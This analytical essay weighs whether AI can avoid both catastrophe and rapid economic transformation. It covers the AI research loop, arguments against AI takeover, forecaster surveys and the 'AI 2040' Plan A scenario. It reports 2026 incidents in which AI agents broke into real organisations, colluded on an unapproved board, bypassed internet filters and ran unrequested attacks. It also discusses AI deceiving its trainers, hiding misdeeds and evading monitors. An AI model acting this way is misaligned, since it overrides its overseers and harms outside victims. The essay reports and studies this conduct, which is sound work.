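The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical of the data. Anthropic's own test results for Claude Mythos Preview implied a large jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Naam says he rescaled them to match public scores and got a less impressive result. OpenAI's own classifier found that agents' success rates on tasks from its researchers generally rose from January to July, but that may be because the researchers learned which tasks to hand over.

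Independent tests suggest that AI helps less once people have done the easy work. The Decoder describes a METR experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and let them spend up to 10,000 dollars each on improving it, but they made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot in an orchard that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. A laboratory that buys more of these robots soon runs out of low apples, though better robots may reach higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude chose a better next step than a human researcher 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from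 51 percent in November 2025. Many sceptics expect AI to lack this kind of judgement.

Todd concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. Most of these figures fit that conclusion. They also fit a loop that is getting stronger but has not yet reached the threshold, so a writer whose scenario runs to 2035 has to explain why the loop would stop strengthening before then.

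### Fast progress with little change outside

A loop could also accelerate without changing the economy much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter for most other work. AI research depends on skills such as programming and optimisation, where a computer can quickly check answers. A loop needs only those skills to keep improving. The same AI might get little better at running a hospital or settling a contract dispute, where good data are scarce and it takes years to learn whether a decision was right.

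In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) writes that it is almost the default story of AI for general superintelligence to arrive soon after AI automates AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, but say it could spread. AI that optimises test scores might discover a method that lets models learn efficiently in new settings, and it could then quickly learn the hospital's work too.

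This case is awkward for a scenario writer because growth and employment could look normal for years while laboratories had systems far ahead of anything on sale. The scenario would meet the definition of no rapid transformation until the laboratories released those systems or lost control of them.

Some researchers therefore consider this world more dangerous than one in which everybody sees AI advancing. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out, and that almost all the evidence about automated AI research comes from what companies choose to publish. Cunningham and colleagues add that a small technical lead could become a large lead in power for one company or government, and that people would have less time to build safeguards. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026),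 in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, ask whether people could still oversee research that moved so fast, and whether safety research would keep up. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development went to safety work.

Events inside laboratories lend some support to this worry. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined Pachocki and others in a warning the same month. Pachocki knows the unpublished evidence better than outside economists do, but a warning about where the loop could lead doesn't measure how strong it is.

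The gap between laboratories and the outside world seems unlikely to stay both large and hidden. Laboratories need revenue to buy chips, so they must sell most of what they build, and outsiders can count data centres. The laboratories also published far more about their own research in 2026 than before. Narrow AI might be less dangerous than AI that is good at everything, but it would not be harmless, since an AI that excels at programming is probably also good at breaking into computers.

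Outsiders still lack an agreed warning sign. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider any scenario of slow progress once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. If "substantially" means that AI leads the work, Anthropic is still some way from that point, with 26 percent of its work at that level on its own scale. If it means that AI does at least large parts of a task under close human direction, Anthropic has already passed that point, with more than 90 percent. Waiting for full automation would be too late, because AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of it. METR (2026) objected that an earlier Anthropic risk report had overlooked the size of this effect.

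## Why capable AI need not end in catastrophe

Slow growth would not keep people in control of AI, so a calm scenario needs a separate explanation of why AI does not cause a disaster.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructs the usual argument for expecting disaster in order to look for gaps in it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of extinction or something equally final). Her version has three steps. Treating human intervention as a separate step gives four premises:

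1. AI systems that outperform people will pursue goals.
2. Those goals will be wrong enough that achieving them would ruin the human future.
3. The systems will gain the means to win a conflict with people.
4. Nobody will stop them in time.

The argument needs all four premises, so one false premise is enough for a calm scenario. If each premise has a 50 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. They are probably not independent, though. Suppose AI turns out to be either very good or very bad at deceiving people, with even odds. In the first case each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true, and in the second 10 percent. Each premise still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that all four are true rises to 33 percent. An author should therefore prefer explanations that would not all fail for the same reason.

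### Pursuing a goal without pursuing everything

The first premise depends on what it means to pursue a goal. An ideal utility maximiser always takes whatever action best serves a single objective. Because more money, energy and influence help with almost any objective, it would have a reason to want control of nearly everything. Grace replies that useful AI need not be like this. Systems that pursue goals range from a thermostat to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees, and she thinks many systems between the two could do their jobs without ever looking for strange new ways to do them. An AI that tries to make Walmart profitable, for example, might forecast demand and plan strategy as a good manager does, without trying to manipulate everybody's brains.

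If single-minded AI does damage whenever its owner describes the objective slightly wrong, people will buy something less single-minded, much as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unforeseen ways. AI can also have short-term goals, and few customers need goals that reach a century ahead. Someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game gains nothing by spending the game raising money for lessons.

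Understanding AI's 2024 essay on AI doom also separates tactics from strategy. The software in a Waymo car may cross a double yellow line to get around a parked vehicle, but Waymo's staff or simpler programs decide which passengers to pick up and what to charge. One reader objected that competition would erase this division, because a company or army whose AI also made strategic decisions would beat one that waited for people. This is a serious objection, and AI that works for many hours without help is already more independent than the systems the essay described. But giving an AI a larger task does not by itself give it a goal that continues after the task is done. The essay's explanation still holds under competition if companies can delegate long projects without giving AI open-ended goals, and nobody has shown yet whether they can.

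Some theorists expect AI to turn itself into a maximiser, because an agent wastes resources when its preferences are inconsistent and so has a reason to correct them. Grace doubts that such corrections reliably produce a maximiser. She imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it decides that oranges and pears are worth the same, its preferences are still circular.

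### Goals that are close enough

Even an AI with ambitious, lasting goals would not be a disaster if its goals were good enough. People disagree about values, so human values span a range. Grace argues that a future shaped by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse than one shaped by other people's values. Showing that training is imperfect does not show that an AI's values would end up too far from human ones, because that depends on how large the errors are.

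Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, argued that human values are fragile. If only the dislike of boredom were left out, the ideal future might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace compares this to calling faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. If AI learns values from examples as it learned faces, it seems unlikely to leave out something essential.

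In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes how this could go well without great effort or insight. An AI that has read a vast amount of human writing may already have a concept like "do what my supervisor is hoping I'll do". A little more training might be enough to make it act on that concept, if the feedback is accurate and covers each step of the work as well as the result. He saw it as a good sign that the best models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for what it achieves, but he guessed that this would change, and laboratories now use far more of it.

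The comparison with faces breaks down if the AI understands that it is in training. An AI with different goals could behave as its trainers hoped until it was free to stop, and training would reward it as much as an AI that shared their goals. An image generator has no reason to pretend in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute faces the same problem. It argues that an AI that took orders too literally, such as a robot that steals paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, would fail early tests and never reach an important job. A deceptive AI would pass those tests. The essay treats deception as an engineering problem in which developers have the advantage, since they can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to look for signs of lying.

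Karnofsky suggests similar defences. Developers could train watchdog AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, while people check a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could also search hard for situations where a system misbehaves. He thinks these defences might work on AI about as capable as people but would get harder with much stronger AI, which may arrive only months later. This explanation is therefore much more convincing in a scenario where the research loop fades than in one where it accelerates.

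He considers three objections to his hopeful picture. AI might outgrow its supervisors too quickly, human-level ability might be hard to produce without dangerous ambitions, and a few hostile systems might win even against many friendly ones. He thinks each is less than 50 percent likely. If each had a 40 percent chance and they were independent, the chance that all three are wrong would be only 22 percent. That is consistent with his claim that people have a better than 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if they do little more to prevent one, but it would not justify a forecast of safety.

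### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, matters here and intelligence does not. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools have made them vastly more powerful. On this view, AI could cause a catastrophe by first gaining power as its capability grows and then escaping control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly expect the first step and try to prevent the second by giving AI the right goals.

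To prevent the first, Narayanan and Kapoor would give each system access to only the data and tools its task requires, make its actions reversible, stop it automatically when it crosses a limit, and have auditors check it. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without really checking them or lose out to less careful competitors.

Grace uses historical examples to distinguish a person's intelligence from the power that shared technology provides. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's exceptional ability. An AI twice as clever as anyone alive would add to shared technology, but would not have private technology twice as good. Its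 owners would also receive the money for its work. And taking over the world would take so much effort and money that there is an easier way to achieve most goals.

These points apply much better to one system than to many. A company that can run one highly capable AI may be able to run a hundred thousand copies, matching the number of staff on the Manhattan Project. Grace accepts that the outcome probably depends on the total amount of AI thinking and on how much of it serves the AI's own ends.

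AI's physical dependence on people is a better protection against large numbers of AI copies. The copies run on chips that companies own, with electricity from power stations that people operate, so an AI that wiped out humanity today would soon stop running. Capable robots would remove this protection and also remove physical work as a bottleneck on growth. Dependence also doesn't rule out permanent loss of control, since an AI could keep people alive and working without letting them decide anything important.

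An AI without robots might also persuade people to act for it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People often give to charity willingly, so this does not quite test the prediction, but it makes it harder to defend a scenario that relies on AI being unpersuasive.

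### Many systems, many owners

Even if AI systems could gain power, no single system would necessarily gain enough to take over. The world has far more computing power than one copy of a model can use efficiently, so a company earns most by running many copies for many customers. The essay from Understanding AI compares this to chess, where a person loses to the best program but has a much better chance when using a powerful program of their own. Karnofsky argues that if training usually works, friendly systems will greatly outnumber hostile ones and can help people repair security holes and monitor other AI.

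Grace thinks the argument for catastrophe proves too much, because most of it applies equally to large companies. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and do things that no individual could. They cause real problems, but other organisations mostly keep those problems manageable. Companies do consist of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes. Grace replies that this difference is not part of the argument for catastrophe, so anyone who relies on it has to add it.

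Having many AIs check one another helps less if they are copies of the same model, because they may all share the same fault, and only a few companies train the strongest models. It also helps less if attacking is much easier than defending. A scenario is more convincing when its checks work differently from the AI they restrain, such as systems from rival companies or a bank that holds large payments for review.

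Competition may weaken the checks by letting careless companies get ahead of careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this kind of competition was common in industries such as steamboats, mining and aviation, and that it ended when regulators made companies bear the cost of poor safety. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, so an author who borrows their argument still has to explain what armies do.

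### The incidents of 2026

The fourth premise is that nobody stops the systems in time. The writer of a calm scenario can counter this by having AI fail in small ways first and people learn from the failures. A scenario that starts in late 2026 can include real failures.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

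At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

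None of these events came close to a catastrophe, but they weaken several explanations. The agents found routes that nobody had intended, which Grace's more limited systems would not do. Hundreds of them cooperated when they might have checked one another. The break-ins also happened during testing, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to arise mainly when people deploy AI. The events fit two other explanations better. An agent trying to find out how a test is scored has a goal that probably ends with the test, and breaking into a software company does not give it control of power stations.

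People responded fairly quickly to the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. The company disclosed it on 16 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI later paused some training and shelved a model release. However, an outsider reported the attack before OpenAI had traced it.

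It is less clear that the models themselves have improved. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) describes tests of an early version of Astra with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for on targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 percent. Ordinary users get a version with safeguards, so preventing such attacks depends heavily on those safeguards working.

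Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Cold Takes) describes how correcting AI systems could go wrong. In its scenario, companies catch AI systems faking research data and stealing money, and train them not to. Known incidents fall only because the systems have learned not to get caught, like the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean until his doping came to light. Managers nevertheless present the decline as proof that larger models will be safer still. Punishing an AI for misdeeds discovered much later also teaches it to plan far ahead, so correction could turn short-term goals into the long-term ones that make AI dangerous.

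The objection that correction may teach an AI to hide bad behaviour is strongest when the correction consists only of more training. Better isolation, complete records and limits on access restrain an AI whatever its motives. A scenario can also include evidence that would distinguish good behaviour from concealment. If AI is becoming safer, both laboratories and outsiders should discover fewer incidents. If only the laboratories' count falls, the systems may have learned what their developers look for.

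If firms run ten times as many agents each year, the share of runs that go wrong must fall tenfold each year just to keep the number of incidents level. A scenario's author should explain how that happens or why more frequent incidents stay small. For example, the agents' goals may last only as long as their tasks, or victims may notice the harm within days and owners may be able to shut the agents down. Each of these explanations could stop applying as AI gets more access and works alone for longer.

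### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

An AI that does exactly what its user wants will also help a user who wants to do harm, so none of the first three explanations rules out a disaster that people cause deliberately.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers cannot prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, because the harm comes from how the attacker combines harmless pieces of work. They would rely mainly on other defences, such as email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and, for biological weapons, checks on the purchase of materials. Defenders can also use AI to search their own software for faults and repair them before attackers find them, and Google has already added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. Restricting AI could therefore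 leave defenders worse off while determined attackers train their own models.

The case for avoiding catastrophe is most convincing where defenders can repair things quickly. A software company may issue a fix within days, but a hospital may take years to install it, and nobody can patch the human body against a new virus. If a billion people used highly capable AI and one in ten million wanted to cause mass deaths, defenders would have to stop a hundred people. Most of them would still have to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, which gives screening a chance to catch them. In a calm scenario, those physical steps have to stay difficult even as AI gives better advice and robots become more skilled.

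The latest forecasts suggest that ordinary crime would be costly but bearable. The FBI recorded nearly 21 billion dollars of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected 46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and 70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Even the higher figure is well under half a percent of American output.

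Political misuse may do more lasting damage. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Obedient AI could help make such a change permanent, because a government that uses it for policing and administration needs fewer people to cooperate.

### What forecasters expect

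Forecasters disagree much more about the danger of highly capable AI than about whether it will arrive. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of people within five years (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave a 9 percent chance of catastrophe and a 1 percent chance of extinction. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the figures for AI alone.

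The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports the outcome. The two studies asked different people different questions, so the table does not show a trend.

| Median chance by 2100, percent | AI experts or worried group | Superforecasters or sceptics |
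|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI (2022 tournament) | 12 | 2.1 |
| Extinction caused by AI (2022 tournament) | 3 | 0.38 |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI (2023 collaboration) | 20 | 0.12 |

Eight weeks of discussion barely changed the two groups' estimates of the risk of catastrophe, which had started at 25 percent for the worried group and 0.10 percent for the sceptics. Many participants said that the arguments were not what had moved them. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both also expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a probability of 88 percent in the worried group and 90 percent among the sceptics. Dividing each group's final median for catastrophe by its median for such AI gives a rough risk of catastrophe if such AI arrives,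 about 23 percent for the worried group and 0.13 percent for the sceptics.

The sceptics' forecast is close to a calm scenario, but less so over longer periods. They expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, while the worried group expected this around 2045. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with the worried group's 40 percent.

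The groups also differed in their starting points, with the sceptics beginning from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and the worried group from the many species that died out after humans arrived. A reader of the summary noted that the worried group put first the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. On that view, the four premises describe what happens by default, and anyone who predicts survival has to defend the longer chain of assumptions.

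The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theory but said they would respond to demonstrations, and its absence would reassure the worried group. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their views.

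Otherwise their questions differed. The worried group most wanted to know about progress in aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics most wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. Neither group would learn much from AI's near-term economic effects. The answer to one of the best shared questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. The break-ins of 2026 are relevant to the sceptics' questions, though agents that attack a company to learn about a test are weaker evidence than AI that seeks power for its own use.

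Past accuracy does not settle whether experts or superforecasters are right about long-term risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both had underestimated AI progress on three well-known tests, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that researchers will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk from those who don't.

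The 2026 survey asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, again defined as the death of 10 percent of people within five years, under different rates of AI progress. If progress is slow, the median expert put the chance at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, those figures rise to 5 and 10 percent. So these experts think a catastrophe of that size is unlikely even with highly capable AI. But their estimates exclude a permanent loss of control that kills few people, so they understate the chance of catastrophe in the broader sense.

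Experts on the same panel also expect such AI to arrive eventually. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a midpoint estimate of 2050 for when that would happen, if it does.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of one by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Both groups thought that such a disaster, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035, which for the experts implies a probability of about 31 percent by that year. They most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. The survey closed on 10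 June 2026, before the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere became public.

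## Scenarios in which people choose to hold AI back

Some authors don't expect bottlenecks and slow adoption to hold AI back, so they write scenarios in which governments or companies decide to limit it. The most detailed is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote it with four others as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

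They expect AI to dominate the American presidential election of 2028, and in their story the next president makes a deal with China. The deal would delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task) from 2030 to 2040.

### What the United States and China agree to

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. Each regulates its own companies, so no world regulator is needed, and firms such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training and selling AI below the ceiling. Other countries join later in return for access to the AI and a share of the wealth. The authors think China would accept because it shares many American fears about AI and, being behind, would gain from a deal that keeps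 the two countries level.

Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. The two governments order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check that they comply. To find the chips already in use, they look for data centres with very large power supplies and check the manufacturers' sales records. This would locate an estimated 98.5 percent of them. The owners then move the chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's inspectors install monitoring equipment, which would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report an initial cost of a few billion dollars and an extra 0.1 to 1 percent on the price of each new data centre.

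Companies must also publish how they train their models, but not the weights, which are the numbers that make up a finished model. Companies gain less by racing for a discovery they can't keep secret, and outsiders can see whether a company is taking risks.

The scenario discourages a breakdown of the deal in a stranger way. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal collapses, neither country can defend its data centres, so each destroys its own before the other can seize them. Both then fall back on a smaller stock of chips set aside at the start. This is meant to keep a collapse from leaving things worse than before the deal. Kokotajlo points out that the world's computing power would have grown ten or even a hundredfold in the meantime, so a new race would run much faster than the one the deal had stopped.

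### What they ban, and why they stop where they do

The scenario has no fixed list of banned research, and a passage quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, shows how one ban comes about. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which lets an AI keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators are alarmed because they judge a model's safety before its release, and a model that keeps learning could gain untested abilities. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they argue and threaten each other, and both countries ban the method.

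Other limits are more general. AI sold to the public should be bad at AI research, and nobody may release new advanced models for anyone to download and run. The proposal also favors progress from more chips over progress from better methods, because governments can guard a building full of chips but can't stop a published idea from spreading.

In the mid-2030s both countries pause AI development once AI is about as good as the best human experts. Companies keep it in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. AI systems from rival companies and countries watch it for misbehaviour. Billions of copies then work on making stronger AI trustworthy. Around 2040 the researchers are confident enough to give AI a veto over dangerous actions such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after. If the research fails, the pause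 can continue.

The paper gives three reasons for not waiting longer. Agreements between rivals break down, as the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia did. A secret project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips could reach a decisive advantage in a little over a decade. And as chips and methods improve, a dangerous AI would eventually need so little computing power that inspectors could no longer find everyone able to build it.

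*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a 50 percent chance that such a deal breaks down or badly degrades within ten years, and a chance of about 20 percent that a secret project overtakes it. If the two risks were independent, the deal would survive both for a decade only 40 percent of the time. The co-author also thinks a badly run slowdown can be worse than none, because it uses up political support while chips accumulate. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does. Together, those figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that countries adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe.

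### Ten years without superintelligence, and no calm

Life would still change very quickly during this slowdown. According to Rodriguez and Cox, output grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and countries use tradable permits for computing power to hold growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. Everyone receives a public payment, which Alexander puts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steeply falling prices. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which average real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. If output grew as much, it would rise by about 70 percent a year.

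*AI 2040* therefore avoids catastrophe but not rapid transformation. Its main decision, to stop AI at the level of the best human experts, guards against loss of control but does little to slow the economy, because AI at that level can already do most paid work. The separate cap on growth, one doubling a year, still allows roughly thirty times the growth the world is used to. The scenario was never meant to prevent the boom, and Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

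A writer who wanted a calm world could keep the deal and lower the cap, but that would weaken the deal, because growth pays for the public payments that reconcile people to losing their jobs, and a country whose growth is held down has more to gain from leaving. It would be easier to keep the deal and let something else slow the economy, as Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks would happen. Quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he objects that Plan A moves too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal and built into working organisations. The response says that its authors have explained their growth forecast at length and that Krier does not engage with the explanation. If he is right about the economy, the deal could still prevent a catastrophe. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees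 that much slower economic effects would not change the central recommendations.

Such a scenario would avoid both catastrophe and rapid transformation, but only if the deal lasted and bottlenecks kept limiting economic growth. Its author could no longer use the boom to explain why voters and governments keep supporting the deal.

### Other decisions, other deciders

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people choose to hold AI back much later and with far less time. Researchers find evidence in 2027 that the newest AI has been deceiving them, and a committee of company leaders and government officials votes to slow down. The company shuts that AI off, goes back to an older model and trains successors whose reasoning people can read. The government gives the company its American rivals' chips to keep it ahead of China. Superintelligence still arrives in 2028, and the American and Chinese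 AI systems then negotiate a treaty. The pause lasts months and depends on a lead that happens to be large enough. thezvi calls this ending a "hail mary pass", a desperate attempt that shows a good outcome is possible in theory.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, describes two gentler futures for 2035 in *Two new AI futures mapped out*. It calls them starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements". One is built on Tool AI, powerful systems with limited agency that people can control. Such a system might design a drug or check a contract, but it would not run a company by itself. The other is built on "d/acc", roughly defensive and decentralised acceleration. The idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who contributed to the institute's project. Its supporters want society to speed up technologies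 that protect people without concentrating power. thezvi quotes Buterin's list, which includes software that engineers can prove correct, secure open hardware, pandemic defences and reliable food supplies.

| | The decision | Who must make it | What would keep others from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040* | Pause at the level of top human experts | American and Chinese leaders | Inspected chips, published methods, the threat of losing data centres |
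| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Shut down a suspect AI and rebuild | A committee of company and government leaders | A lead in chips, then a treaty |
| Tool AI | Do without general autonomous agents | Developers, regulators and customers | Laws on agents, or buyers who distrust them |
| d/acc | Develop defences first | Many funders, firms and governments | Little, since defences help even if others race |

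Choosing to build tool AI is the only one of these decisions that could reduce both dangers. A system that waits for instructions has little opportunity to pursue goals of its own, and the people instructing it become a bottleneck on growth. Defensive technology requires the least agreement, and Buterin recommends it because it is worth having whether or not superintelligence is near. But it does not limit how fast the economy changes, and thezvi thinks it would not be enough if superintelligence arrived.

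### Would rivals agree?

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would sign a deal to avoid falling behind. American AI models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and its leaders may not believe that eight months could cost them their independence. One of the scenario's authors concedes that this would significantly weaken China's motive, but replies that a closer race would give the United States more reason to want a deal. That helps only if there is some size of lead at which both countries would want one. Others told thezvi that China would refuse any deal that locked in American superiority and America would refuse any deal that did not, in which case the two would never agree.

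According to the same critique, the deal lacks an adequate procedure for settling disputes. The scenario describes in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's computing power, but it leaves disputes about what to ban to two leaders bargaining by telephone. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes. The scenario's author replies that even a deal this loose would be better than none, and invites proposals for a better procedure.

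The critic's comparison with nuclear deterrence is harder to answer. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, so each side knows when the other has attacked. Governments would have no signal that clear when an AI project was about to run away, and would have to rely on a panel of experts who disagree. A government might also start the mutual destruction for other reasons, such as having an economy that depended less on AI chips.

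### Could anyone check?

Judging by the scenario and its supplements, inspectors could probably find the big data centres, because a building that uses a power station's entire output is hard to hide. It is less certain that they could find the small remainder. The median estimate in these sources is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about such projects.

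Publishing training methods makes this problem worse. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a co-author of the plan estimates that a secret project could use 38 percent of all AI progress if companies published everything, and 7 percent if they shared almost nothing. But outsiders would see 90 percent of the information that matters for safety decisions in the first case and none in the second. The plan calls for openness because its authors fear bad regulation more than leaks.

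Inspectors could also do their job perfectly and still fail to stop a dangerous project. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that incentives that deter deliberate cheating can't stop an official from interpreting ambiguous evidence in the way that suits him.

If all AI runs in inspected buildings, governments gain access to much of what people do with it. The scenario guarantees that users' requests won't be stored, but only for use on up to the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips worldwide. It allows up to 100 billion chips' worth of use, a million times as much, without that protection. The author who replied says the plan would still work with far more private use and without the ban on downloadable models. The answer to Krier adds that the American government can already look inside data centres, and that the plan would let the public see too. That is a fair reply about research,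 but it does not protect private conversations. One commenter thinks the governments that signed the deal would have every reason to drop the privacy rules and keep the rest.

### Would tools lose to agents?

Tool AI has to compete with agents in every market. Suppose a job takes twenty steps, and the AI needs two minutes for each. An agent finishes in 40 minutes. A tool that waits ten minutes after each step for a person to decide what comes next needs four hours. Even if the agent gets only 36 percent of such jobs right, as in the earlier example with 95 percent reliability per step, it succeeds after an average of 2.8 attempts, or a little under two hours. Customers would choose the tool only where failures do serious harm or are hard to notice. Those cases include surgery, bank transfers and the control of power stations, but exclude a great deal of office work, which would go to agents.

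A rule against agents would also be difficult to enforce. A short program can turn a tool into an agent by feeding the tool's answers back to it as new instructions, and an inspector who counts chips would not detect this. The Tool AI future might therefore need monitoring as intrusive as that in *AI 2040*. By late 2026, the rule would also take away agents that people already use. Research staff at OpenAI use several days of agent work for every day of their own, and companies that have reorganised around agents would lobby to keep them.

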